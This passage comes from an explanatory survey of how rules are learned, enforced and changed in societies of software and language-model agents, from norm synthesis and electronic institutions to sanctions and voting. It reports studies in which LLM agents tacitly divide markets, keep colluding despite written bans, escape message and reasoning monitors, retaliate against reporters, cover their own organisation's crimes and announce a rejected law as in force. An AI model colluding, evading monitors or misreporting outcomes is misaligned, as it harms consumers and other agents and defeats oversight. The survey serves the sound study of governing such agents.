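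SIMON, a successor to IRON, generalises sooner. IRON adopts the norm "give way to emergency vehicles" only after it has found a separate norm for each kind, whereas SIMON can infer it from the norms for ambulances and police cars before any fire engine has appeared. If the general norm then fails for fire engines, SIMON goes back to narrower norms. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues report in *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* that the best version of SIMON needed about 41 per cent fewer norms than IRON, with 59 per cent fewer conditions in total. SIMON's norms were about as effective as IRON's, but took longer to settle.

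Choosing norms is still hard when they are learned from experience. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports that finding even one conditional norm that correctly separates good records of behaviour from bad ones is NP-complete. IRON avoids an exhaustive search by proposing norms only for conflicts that have already happened. Each kind of conflict therefore has to occur at least once, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a real road.

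IRON also looks for the cause of a conflict only in the step just before it. In the example of the single violation at the pool, the stock runs out in round 5 because of what a member took in round 1, but IRON would attribute the conflict to the claims in round 5, which were all within the quota. Morales and colleagues left the search for earlier causes to future work.

### Rules written by language models

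IRON can propose only norms that fit its fixed grammar, whereas a language model can propose any rule it can put into words. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which each of twelve agents wrote itself a one-sentence strategy for sharing resources. The more successful half survived each game, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This process evolved individual strategies, each of which bound only the agent that wrote it.

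Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved a list of rules for a whole society. In their game, two teams of three agents collect wood, stone and gems for building projects on a small grid. Every ten turns, the game eliminates the agent that has delivered the least, so an agent can improve its own chances by sabotaging others. After 40 turns, the society receives a score:

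*S* = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and a negative total counts as 0. Because the game always eliminates four of the six agents, survival cannot exceed one third and the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search keeps three separate populations of ten rule lists. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, studies how the agents behaved and rewrites mostly the better lists. The program tests each new list in two games, and every five rounds the best lists spread to the other populations. The same model also plays all the agents. After 30 rounds, the researchers compared the winning list with three others, using ten games for each:

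| Rules | Score | Productivity | Social actions, such as messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and look after yourself | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written in one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved list contains seven rules in order of priority. The most important, which did not appear until round 23, requires agents to deposit any resource their team needs immediately. Others require them to gather what the team lacks most, to announce a find only if it includes at least two resources, and to avoid aggression unless attacked. Agents that had to be "helpful" often spent a turn announcing their position while still carrying wood. Under the evolved rules, agents delivered the wood, and their teammates could predict this.

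The comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers' version of "be helpful, harmless and honest" told agents to gather and deposit resources, but not when to deposit them or which rule took priority. Claude was given a description of the game, but was told that there was no explicit winner and could not test and revise its rules. A person or model with 30 rounds of feedback might have found similar rules. The search also needed some luck. Three runs with a single population reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, while two runs with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577.

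The evolved rules suit the game they evolved in, and Kumar and colleagues have not tested them in another. Silence was efficient in that game because every agent could infer what its teammates would do. In the group bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, one user's special request had to reach another user's agent, so a rule that discouraged messages would probably have caused more failures. This kind of search finds rules that raise the score it is given, so it does not protect anything the designers leave out of the score, such as fairness between the teams.

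## Enforcing rules while the society runs

Even a well-chosen quota cannot protect the shared pool if B can ignore it. When B asks for 15 units, the pool's software can refuse the request (regimentation) or deliver the units and penalise B afterwards (enforcement). Refusal prevents the harm, but it works only for acts that must pass through the software, so it can't make B return 5 units that B has already used. Penalties can give B a reason to return them, but only if somebody detects the violation and B has something to lose.

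### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution places software between the agents and everything they can affect. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) describe AMELI, a general-purpose version of this software. Designers draw an institution's rules in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, which saves them as a file. AMELI reads the file and runs the institution, so changing the rules requires a new file but no new program.

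The file describes five things, which Esteva and colleagues illustrate with a market:

| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | What kind of participant an agent is | Buyer, seller, trade manager |
| Scenes | The activities, each with its own sequence of steps | A meeting room for matching traders, and trade rooms for bidding |
| Permitted messages | Who may send what at each step | After a round of bidding, a buyer may accept only the lowest offer |
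| Paths between scenes | Where an agent may go next in its role | A trader leaves the meeting room and enters a trade room as a buyer or seller |
| Norms | Which duties a message creates | A buyer that accepts an offer must pay |

Agents from outside never communicate with each other directly. AMELI gives each one a "governor", a program that handles all its messages:

1. A buyer sends a bid to its governor.
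2. The governor forwards the bid to the scene manager, a program that runs the trade room.
3. The scene manager checks the bid against the rules for that role and step.
4. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the state of the auction and passes the bid to the recipients' governors. If not, the buyer's governor reports the failure, and no other trader receives the bid.

In one run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to order 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the order. An agent only has to be able to connect to its governor, and AMELI needs no information about how the agent works, so the same design could accommodate language-model agents. The governor also lists the agent's outstanding duties, but it cannot make a buyer pay, so a market still needs a consequence for buyers that default.

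*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests whether such guarantees survive when the agents change. In its simulated mining settlement, a central ledger accepts or refuses every act and gives a reason for each refusal. The researchers damaged the agents' cognitive mechanisms, shut agents down in the middle of a task, gave them false information, and finally replaced all of them with a language model. The ledger never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that work was finished, and restarted agents could recover their duties from it.

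The refusals kept the record accurate but did not make the agents act sensibly. In one set of runs, an agent with a false belief attempted the same impossible delivery about 828 times in a simulated week. All 2,581 of the language model's claims of finished work were true, so its runs did not test whether the ledger would reject a false claim. No agent in the study looked for a way around the ledger, though a capable agent might.

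### Blocking a command with a physical model

AMELI checks messages, but many rules limit physical conditions such as the temperature of a room. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes placing a model of the building between the agents and the equipment. The model predicts the effect of each command, and the software blocks any command that might break a limit.

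Ghoroghi works through an invented example. On a summer afternoon, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay an office building to use 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00. The building operator's agent proposes to reduce the cooling, but no occupied room may exceed 28 degrees. The model's temperature predictions have a margin of error of 1.2 degrees at 95 per cent confidence, and the software adds this margin to the prediction when it checks the 28-degree limit.

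| | First proposal | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the cooling water | 3 degrees warmer | 2 degrees warmer, after extra cooling beforehand |
| Power saved | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Highest predicted temperature | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| Prediction plus margin | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Decision | Blocked | Allowed |

The refusal includes the limit, the margin and the hours affected, so the operator's agent can correct its proposal. The exchange takes 47 seconds from the grid's request to final approval.

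The rooms may still exceed 28 degrees if the model leaves something out, such as an unusually large number of visitors, or if its error is larger than the margin. Blocking a command also does not stop the building from warming up. Ghoroghi therefore requires a certified fallback schedule for the equipment after every refusal, and monitoring after every approval. During a heatwave with a broken chiller, even the fallback might break the limit. Commands that are safe individually can also combine to use up the same spare cooling.

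Commands that the software wrongly blocks are harder to detect than commands it wrongly allows. A thermometer will show the effect of a wrongly allowed command, but a blocked command never runs, so no measurement can show that it would have been safe. Auditors have to replay the blocked command on a more detailed model, using that day's weather and occupancy. An operator that learned only from visible mistakes would keep making the software stricter.

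Ghoroghi would block commands when the harm is immediate, when it falls on people who cannot renegotiate, and when the software can check the command in time. A single event adds little to carbon emissions, and forecasts of its effect are uncertain, so Ghoroghi would account for emissions later from meter readings and penalise agents that persistently exceed their allowance.

At the pool, software that blocks claims above 10 units guarantees that nobody receives more than that through a claim, but the stock may still not return to 100 because a drought can slow its growth.

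### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a self-interested agent if breaking the rule costs at least as much, on average, as it brings in. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this condition as

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, *S* is the loss from the sanction, and Δ*π* is the gain from the violation. Suppose that B takes 5 extra units and the monitor detects this half the time. The sanction must then cost B at least 10 units. The pool could, for example, take back the 5 extra units and fine B another 5. Taking back only the extra units would be enough only if detection were certain.

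| Chance of detection | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient sanction for 5 extra units | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

If B owns only 20 units, it cannot pay a fine of 50. When detection is that unlikely, the designers have to improve the monitor, use a penalty other than a fine, or block the act.

The sanction must also account for everything B can gain before the monitor acts. If the monitor needs four rounds of evidence, B can gain 20 units in that time, so with a 50 per cent chance of detection the sanction must be 40.

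A fixed fine can encourage large violations. With a fine of 10 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, B breaks even on average by taking 5 extra units, but gains 15 on average by taking 20. A sanction of twice the excess would make B break even on average in both cases. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a related model of cartels, by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines alone do not change the price that a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

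The condition assumes that agents take future losses into account, and some may not. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their rebuilt town 79 times, always with Grok agents, because Grok's town had been the most violent in the original experiment. In 18 runs, the software blocked all 341 attempted crimes. When the software instead let crimes happen and sanctioned the offenders afterwards, they typically offended again within about one simulated hour. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them.

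Better detection seemed to influence some of the other agents. When victims could report from anywhere, a signed record of every act proved 92 per cent of reports, while witnesses alone proved 42 per cent. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. Keeping the record without using it for refusals or sanctions made no difference.

One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that part of the study. The evidence that sanctions failed therefore comes mostly from one agent running on one model. The researchers also designed the software they tested, which gave them an interest in the outcome, though they registered their plans in advance and published all the runs.

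### How two firms divided a market

Fines are more likely to work on agents that are trying to maximise profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested them on a problem that Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms, each run by a language-model agent, sell products A and B. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make. If the firms make *Q* units of a product between them, its price is 100 − *Q*/2. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while firm 2 can make A for 50 and B for 40.

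The agents cannot send each other messages. They see the results of the last 15 rounds, keep notes for themselves, and have instructions to maximise long-run profit. They do not know that the game lasts 50 rounds.

Economists call this Cournot competition. Its usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. The table compares that benchmark with a market in which each firm makes only its cheaper product and sets the most profitable quantity.

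| Per round | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 46.7 of A, 26.7 of B | 60 of A |
| Firm 2's output | 26.7 of A, 46.7 of B | 60 of B |
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |

A firm in the divided market could earn another 200 in a single round by also making 20 units of its rival's product. If the rival responded by returning to full competition, both firms would lose 356 in every following round, so a patient firm has a reason not to make its rival's product.

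Lin and colleagues found this pattern without telling the agents to collude. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with one product to itself, and neither returned to a market it had left. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, fell to about 73 per cent of its competitive level. One agent's notes included a reminder to watch for retaliation. The firms also divided the market in a run where their costs differed by only 1 instead of 10.

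A divided market does not prove that a threat of retaliation keeps the firms from deviating. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) warns that a measure of outcomes cannot distinguish a cartel that punishes defectors from a pattern that arose in some other way. It recommends forcing one agent to deviate and observing how the others respond, much as Calvano and colleagues did with a price cut. In the divided market, an investigator could make firm 1 produce B for one round and check whether firm 2 starts making A.

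### A governance graph for the market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write their rules in a format called ABDICO, which splits each rule into six parts:

| Part | Content of the main rule |
|---|---|
| Attribute (who) | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic (must, may or must not) | Must |
| Aim | Choose independently |
| Object | Its production quantities |
| Condition | The detector finds evidence of collusion in public market data |
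| Or else | The firm's standing changes from "active" to "warning" |

The "or else" part connects the rule to a governance graph, a public, machine-readable list of the standings a firm can have and the steps between them. The software can take only the steps on this list, and it records each step it takes in a log that nobody can edit. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), lists ISLANDER and AMELI among the foundations of this approach. Unlike AMELI's scene manager, the software here relies on penalties rather than rejecting a firm's choice for being collusive, except when it suspends a firm.

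Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Each firm's prompt shows both firms' standings, its own penalties and advice on how to recover.
2. The firms choose their quantities.
3. A detector checks the public record. It looks for firms that change output together, firms whose quantities stay nearly equal for several rounds, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that specialises in one product.
4. If the detector finds enough evidence, a second program, the controller, changes the firm's standing and applies the consequence.
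5. The market sets the prices, and the agents update their notes.

The detector uses fixed numerical thresholds and no language model, so the same data always produce the same finding. It measures dominance by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. This concentration index is 0.5 when two firms split a product's market equally and 1 when one firm has the whole market.

The penalties rise in steps, starting with a warning that costs the firm nothing. Fines are 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm cannot produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

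The graph also allows sanctions to end or be reduced. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and can use it to reduce its fine by one level. The fine can't be reduced while the concentration index is above 0.65, because the market is then still divided.

With the profits in the table above, even the lowest fine could deter firms from dividing the market. A firm earning 1,800 would lose 630 to a 35 per cent fine, but gains only 356 by dividing the market. Fines at that level would satisfy the deterrence condition if they applied in at least 57 per cent of rounds.

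### Results with and without enforcement

The experiment tested firms under three conditions: no rules, a fixed written ban on collusion and market division in their prompts, and the governance graph. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs shared a model and three were mixed. Each pair played 15 times in each condition, giving 90 runs per condition.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave every run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), depending on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels. In the worked example, the concentration index rises by 86 per cent, from 0.54 under competition to 1 in the divided market, which counts as severe.

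| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier for all six pairs of models. The written prohibition had mixed effects, lowering the mean for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Even under enforcement, every run showed at least mild signs of collusion.

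The threat of penalties was not enough to make most firms comply from the start. The software acted in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those runs, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. Because sanctions were needed so often, the firms probably changed their behaviour largely in response to the warnings and fines they received, rather than the threat of them. The software also rejected 244 requests for a suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

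### Other explanations for the improvement

Enforcement may have changed measured collusion more than the harm to buyers, because the detector penalises the same concentration and specialisation that determine the collusion tier. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. The price is then 70, the same as in the divided market, and each firm earns 1,500, more than the 1,444 it would earn under competition. But the run would be in tier 0, because neither firm dominates a product or specialises.

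The detector might pick up the firms' nearly equal quantities, but the collusion tier would not reflect them. No run reached tier 0, so the firms never hid their collusion this completely, though a partial shift this way would also have improved their scores. The main results do not include prices or consumer surplus, which would show whether buyers benefited. Total profits fell from about 79,800 without rules to 66,800 with enforcement, but fines may explain part of that drop.

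The comparison with the written prohibition is also uneven. Under enforcement, each prompt contained the firm's latest standing and advice to "diversify across commodities", while the prohibition never changed and gave a firm no feedback on its conduct. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the feedback and advice rather than the fines. Running the same notices without fines, and the same fines without advice, would help separate these effects.

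Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used pilot runs to choose the best settings for fines and credits, but they do not describe a similar search for the best wording of the prohibition. However, they fixed the settings before collecting the 90 runs, so the result was not simply picked as the best of many attempts.

With two firms, a divided market is easy to recognise. If there were four, two could share product A while the other two shared product B. The concentration index would then be 0.5, below the limit of 0.65 for relief, even though the market would still be divided. The thresholds would have to change with the number of firms, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave larger markets to future work.

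The results are good evidence that monitoring, notices and penalties together change what two firms produce, but weaker evidence that the fines were responsible. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) supports the finding that a written ban does little. It reports that in a different game, in which firms set prices, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 kept colluding even when their prompts told them not to. The paper also argues that penalties after the fact depend on observable violations, whereas such agents can collude without leaving usable evidence.

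### What a monitor can miss

A monitor that reads only messages will miss agents that coordinate without sending any. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a market in which an overseer reads the sellers' messages to one another and scores them from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). The sellers are told in their prompts that they will lose their trading licence if the overseer catches them. Such an overseer would have had nothing to read in the market that Lin and colleagues studied, because the firms coordinated only through what they produced.

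Reading the agents' reasoning may not reveal collusion either. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers steered agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell the two groups apart from their written reasoning.

A monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example with three robots in a building with six offices. A robot may not enter an office that another robot occupies, but cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A and robot 3 in office E. In the first step, the cameras show only robot 1 moving from A to B, which is allowed. In the next step, they show robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have entered A during the first step, which broke the rule because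 A still counted as occupied. In simulations, inferring unobserved actions in this way noticeably increased the number of violations that the monitor found.

The method depends on knowing where the robots started and what moves are possible. Suppose the pool's stock falls by 55 units while the log shows claims from four members of 10 units each. If only the five members can draw on the pool, the fifth must have taken 15. But if the log shows only three of those claims, the other two members took 25 between them, and the monitor cannot tell how they divided it.

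In that situation, weak evidence can do more harm than no evidence. In Marsden and colleagues' simulated mine, saboteurs cut the supports at night. A tribunal then tried to explain the collapses using tool marks and the agents' beliefs, such as who they thought had neglected maintenance. The table shows its verdicts on 102 cases of sabotage under different conditions.

| Evidence | Sabotage identified | Unexplained | Innocent agent blamed |
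|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tool marks and agents' beliefs | 70 | 28 | 4 |
| Clear tool marks only | 75 | 27 | 0 |
| Agents' beliefs only | 0 | 42 | 60 |
| Neither | 0 | 102 | 0 |

When the tool marks were unreadable, the tribunal relied on the agents' beliefs and blamed innocent agents in most cases. Those beliefs were unreliable because none came from an eyewitness. When the researchers added a truthful witness to the sabotage, the tribunal named more of the real culprits in nine of eleven matched runs and never named the wrong agent on the witnesses' evidence. A monitor with gaps in its log therefore needs to be able to return a verdict of "unknown", and should give first-hand reports more weight than general suspicion.

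Even a complete record offers little protection if the party that keeps it is dishonest. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town's records. There were no crimes while the host was honest. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the dishonest organisation, although the rules allowed it.

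The researchers then gave every organisation the same signed record and let each check it independently. The same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The agents could not attack the record-keeping software itself, so the study did not test whether it would withstand a direct attack. At the pool, if B's owner also runs the log, the other members need copies they can check for themselves before they accept a penalty based on it.

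## Letting agents make and change the rules

A fixed quota of 10 units per member suits the shared pool only while five members draw on it and the stock doubles every round. If a sixth member joins and also takes 10, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the third harvest empties the pool. If two of the original five leave, the other three take 30 units a round, 20 fewer than they safely could.

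Designers can replace the number with a formula. If the stock grows by a factor *g* after each harvest and the pool has *n* members, each member can take a share of

(1 − 1/*g*) / *n*

of the stock without shrinking it. That is a tenth for five members and a pool that doubles, but only an eighteenth for six members when a drought has cut *g* to 1.5. The formula still leaves open who counts as a member, who measures *g*, and whether equal shares are right when one member needs more than the others. If such questions keep coming up, the agents need a way to settle them while the society is running.

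### Ostrom's principles and the levels of rules

Game theory predicted that self-interested users of a shared resource would exhaust it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had avoided this by governing the resource themselves. In 1990 she drew eight principles from the arrangements that lasted. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis used these principles as a design for software in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*.

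| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean at the pool |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Only listed members can make a valid claim |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | The limit falls when the stock grows more slowly |
| 3. Those affected help to choose the rules | Members vote on the limit |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | A member checks the log and reports violations |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | B misses one round for a first offence and more for a second |
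| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | B can appeal against a faulty log entry |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise | The company that hosts the pool does not overrule a vote |
| 8. Larger systems built from smaller ones | Several pools on one river each set their own limit under a shared cap |

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Ghoroghi applies them to the office building whose cooling the agents negotiate:

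| Level | What it settles | At the pool | In the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Daily use, monitoring and penalties | Each member may take a tenth of the stock | Rooms stay between 21 and 26 degrees |
| Collective choice | How to change the operational rules | A majority can change the limit | The tenants' agent may accept one degree more in return for payment |
| Constitutional | Who takes part in collective choice, and how | Each owner has one vote | No agreement may take an occupied room above 28 degrees |

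The higher rules stay fixed while agents argue about the lower ones, so everyone knows how the argument will be settled. Changing the higher rules is also harder and takes more resources.

### Why selfish agents might vote for a rule

In some societies the members must supply the resource before they can share it, for example by charging a common battery. Pitt and colleagues describe this with a public-good game. Each of *n* agents has one unit and contributes a part *r* of it, between 0 and 1. Agent *i* then receives

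*u*ᵢ = (*α*/*n*) × (sum of all contributions) + *β*(1 − *r*ᵢ).

The first term is the agent's equal share of what the group produces, and the second is the value of what it kept. The game is a dilemma when *α* is greater than *β*, so that contributing benefits the group, and *α*/*n* is less than *β*, so that it costs the contributor. With five agents, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the payoffs are:

| Agents that contribute everything | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
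|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

An agent gains 0.6 by keeping its unit, whatever the others do, and the other four lose 0.4 each. Selfish agents that choose separately will therefore contribute nothing and end with 1 each. If they instead vote on a binding rule that everyone must contribute, they are choosing between 2 each and 1 each, so even an agent that would free-ride without the rule has a reason to vote for it. Breaking the rule must also have consequences, and a penalty that takes more than 0.6 from a free rider on average is enough.

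### Voting and sanctions as formal rules

Pitt and colleagues wrote Ostrom's first six principles in the event calculus, the formalism used above for the pool's six rules. They assumed the seventh by excluding outside authorities from the model, and left the eighth for later work.

For the third principle, members vote on how to allocate the resource. An agent called the head runs the ballot. In simplified form, two of the rules are:

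```
power(Agent, vote(Motion))  if
    open(Motion)  and
    member(Agent)  and
    not already_voted(Agent, Motion)

obligation(Head, declare(Motion, Winner))  if
    closed(Motion)  and
    Winner follows from the votes under the current voting method
```

Suppose the pool currently serves agents in a queue. At time 1 the head opens a ballot on the allocation method. Agents A and B vote for rationing at times 2 and 3, and the head closes the ballot at time 4. A vote from a visitor, or a second vote from A, would have no effect, because neither the visitor nor A would have the power to cast it. The head must then declare rationing the winner. It does so at time 5, and rationing becomes the rule.

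Members can use the same procedure to change the voting method, for example from a simple count to a run-off. That ballot also needs a voting method, so Pitt and colleagues avoid a regress by fixing one in advance, and they also fix who holds the role of head. If the head had the power to declare any result, a false declaration would change the rule even though the head had broken its duty, so the fixed voting method and the role of head need as much protection as the votes.

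The program applies graduated sanctions by counting each member's reported offences. A sanctioned member temporarily loses the power to request resources. The head can restore that power, but the count stays, so further offences bring heavier sanctions and eventually expulsion. A successful appeal removes the sanction and lowers the count by one.

### The principles in simulation

To test the principles, Pitt and colleagues simulated 120 agents, 100 of which started as members of an institution. Instead of the public-good game, they used a pool that held up to 10,000 units and was refilled from outside. Members together requested about 4,500 units per time step, while the refill varied from at most 3,500 in lean periods to more than 4,500 in good ones. When the pool was more than three-quarters full, members voted for a queue, and otherwise they usually voted for rationing. They ran each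 setting 100 times, for up to 500 steps.

Half of the outsiders stole from the pool in every setting. In some settings half of the members also took up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and 5 per cent took the wrong amount by accident. The last column shows what share of the theoretical maximum the agents obtained.

| Members | Principles in force | Survival and membership | Share obtained |
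|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | The pool runs dry at about step 140 | 30% |
| Honest | 1 and 2 | A fifth of institutions last more than twice as long | 39% |
| Honest | 1 to 3 | All reach step 500 | Nearly 100% |
| Half cheat | 1 to 3 | Four-fifths fail before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 38% |
| Half cheat | 1 to 4 | Very few fail, but well over 50 members are expelled | 50% |
| Half cheat | 1 to 5 | None fail, and many more members stay | 77% |
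| Half cheat | 1 to 6 | Very few fail, and still more members stay | 79% |

Monitoring without graduated sanctions saved the pool by expelling members for a first offence, including many that had made honest mistakes. Graduated sanctions suspended an offender for 5, 10 and then 15 steps before expelling it, which gave it time to reform.

Monitoring could also ruin an institution. Checking a tenth of the members used about 500 units a step, which emptied the pool before step 150 in every run when all the members were honest. When half of them cheated deliberately and nobody made mistakes, 70 per cent of institutions survived with the same checks, but none survived when only 1 per cent of members were checked.

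### Are the principles necessary and sufficient?

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for institutions that last, but their results do not support this as a general claim. Institutions with honest members needed only three of the principles, and close monitoring destroyed them. When some members cheated, the first five principles prevented every failure. Adding appeals led to a few failures, because some cheats won their appeals and had less reason to reform. The researchers also added the principles in a fixed order and never removed one from the full set, so the runs cannot show whether voting, for instance, is still necessary once monitoring and sanctions are in place.

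Voting may have done better because members voted at every step, while the outside authority that replaced them reconsidered the allocation method only every 50 steps, using the same criterion. An outside authority that checked the pool at every step might have done just as well. The experiment therefore shows that adjusting rules quickly helps, but not that letting members choose them does.

Whether the principles are sufficient depends on how the researchers programmed the agents. Punished agents could become more compliant because their program included that response. No agent bribed a voter, formed a faction or lied about the stock, and the monitor's observations were always accurate. The simulation is good evidence that the principles can work together under these conditions, but language-model agents may react to a sanction or a ballot in ways that nobody programmed.

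### Laws written by language-model agents

Rehm let language-model agents pass laws in the harsher version of the pool, where agents can starve. After each harvest, the five agents discuss the situation, and any of them can propose a law as a short Python program. Software tests the program on a copy of the pool and returns any errors. If the program passes the test, the agents vote on it, and a majority puts it into force for all later rounds. A law can change catch limits, move savings between agents, impose penalties or remove a member.

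With a healthy pool, nobody starved in 52.5 per cent of runs without laws and 75 per cent of runs with them. Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, and after adjustment for the number of comparisons in the study, this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). When the pool shrank until it could feed only four agents, at least one agent starved in every run without laws and in all but one of the 40 runs with them.

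As a remedy, the agents often proposed removing one member early enough for the other four to survive. Rehm does not count such a removal as starvation. But across all the runs, laws that visibly named the agent to remove passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. To find out why, Rehm put versions of one removal law to separate votes. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent that would have to leave immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen in a later round. The gap remained when voters saw the full program.

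Letting one agent pass laws by itself raised the share of runs without starvation to 15 per cent. A starting reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5 per cent, or eleven runs, and all five members remained in ten of them. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, but that law did not require anyone to leave.

### Emergence World

Emergence World gave its agents more time and a wider range of laws. Akkil and colleagues explain that in each simulation one model supplied all ten residents, and the residents made the laws. Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune that each simulation was "governed by a different AI", which wrongly suggests that a model ruled over the town. A separate program, the Town Hall Administrator, reviewed proposals and carried out those that passed, but could not make its own.

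Every town started with a constitution of five articles. A proposal passed if 70 per cent of all agents supported it, so the proposer usually needed six others. The residents could add articles, redistribute credits, create new tools and remove one another. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" without giving the number. The published runs ended as follows:

| Model of the residents | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Lawmaking | New articles |
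|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55 to 85% of votes in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | A few proposals before the town died out | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Proposals but no votes | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | The most votes, only about 55% in favour | 15 |

The crime figures come from the company's own summary, in which Akkil and colleagues count 352 crimes in the mixed town. The breakdown by agent in their paper adds up to 237, and they do not explain the difference. They chose cheaper models over the developers' flagships, so the results cannot be used to rank the developers' best systems.

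Every town had a legislature, so the experiment cannot show whether lawmaking helped. The Claude town passed the most laws and had no crime, but it might have been just as peaceful without them. Residents of the Gemini town added twelve articles while crime continued to rise. The prompts also strongly influenced some laws. In the Claude town, the agent Flora, whose role description said that the economy should "punish inaction", proposed a tax on inactive residents.

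Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping. Almost every vote in the Claude town was in favour, although the prompts had asked residents to weigh each proposal rather than vote for everything. Ten agents running on one model may also agree because they reason alike, in which case a vote adds little to one agent's judgement.

Residents did not always know whether a law had passed, and passing one did not guarantee that it took effect. In the mixed town, Flora announced that Article 15 was in force although the residents had rejected it. The administrator marked a proposal to create an eleventh resident as carried out, and the survivors prepared a welcome, but the new agent never appeared. Rehm's laws avoid both problems because the agents vote on the same program that runs.

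### Making some rules harder to change

An entrenched rule requires a more demanding procedure to change than an ordinary rule. In Ghoroghi's building, the tenants' agent can relax the 26-degree limit by one degree if it logs its consent. Changing the 28-degree ceiling requires advance notice, consent from every class of party and a human signature.

To decide which rules need this protection, Ghoroghi adapts a criterion that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed in 1962. They compared the harm that a decision may do to people whose agreement it does not require with the cost of getting more people to agree. Ghoroghi uses the worst case in place of the average, because the parties may have no defensible way to put probabilities on energy prices or the climate decades ahead. A rule should be entrenched if

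worst harm to others if those present can change it > worst cost of the rigidity and delay.

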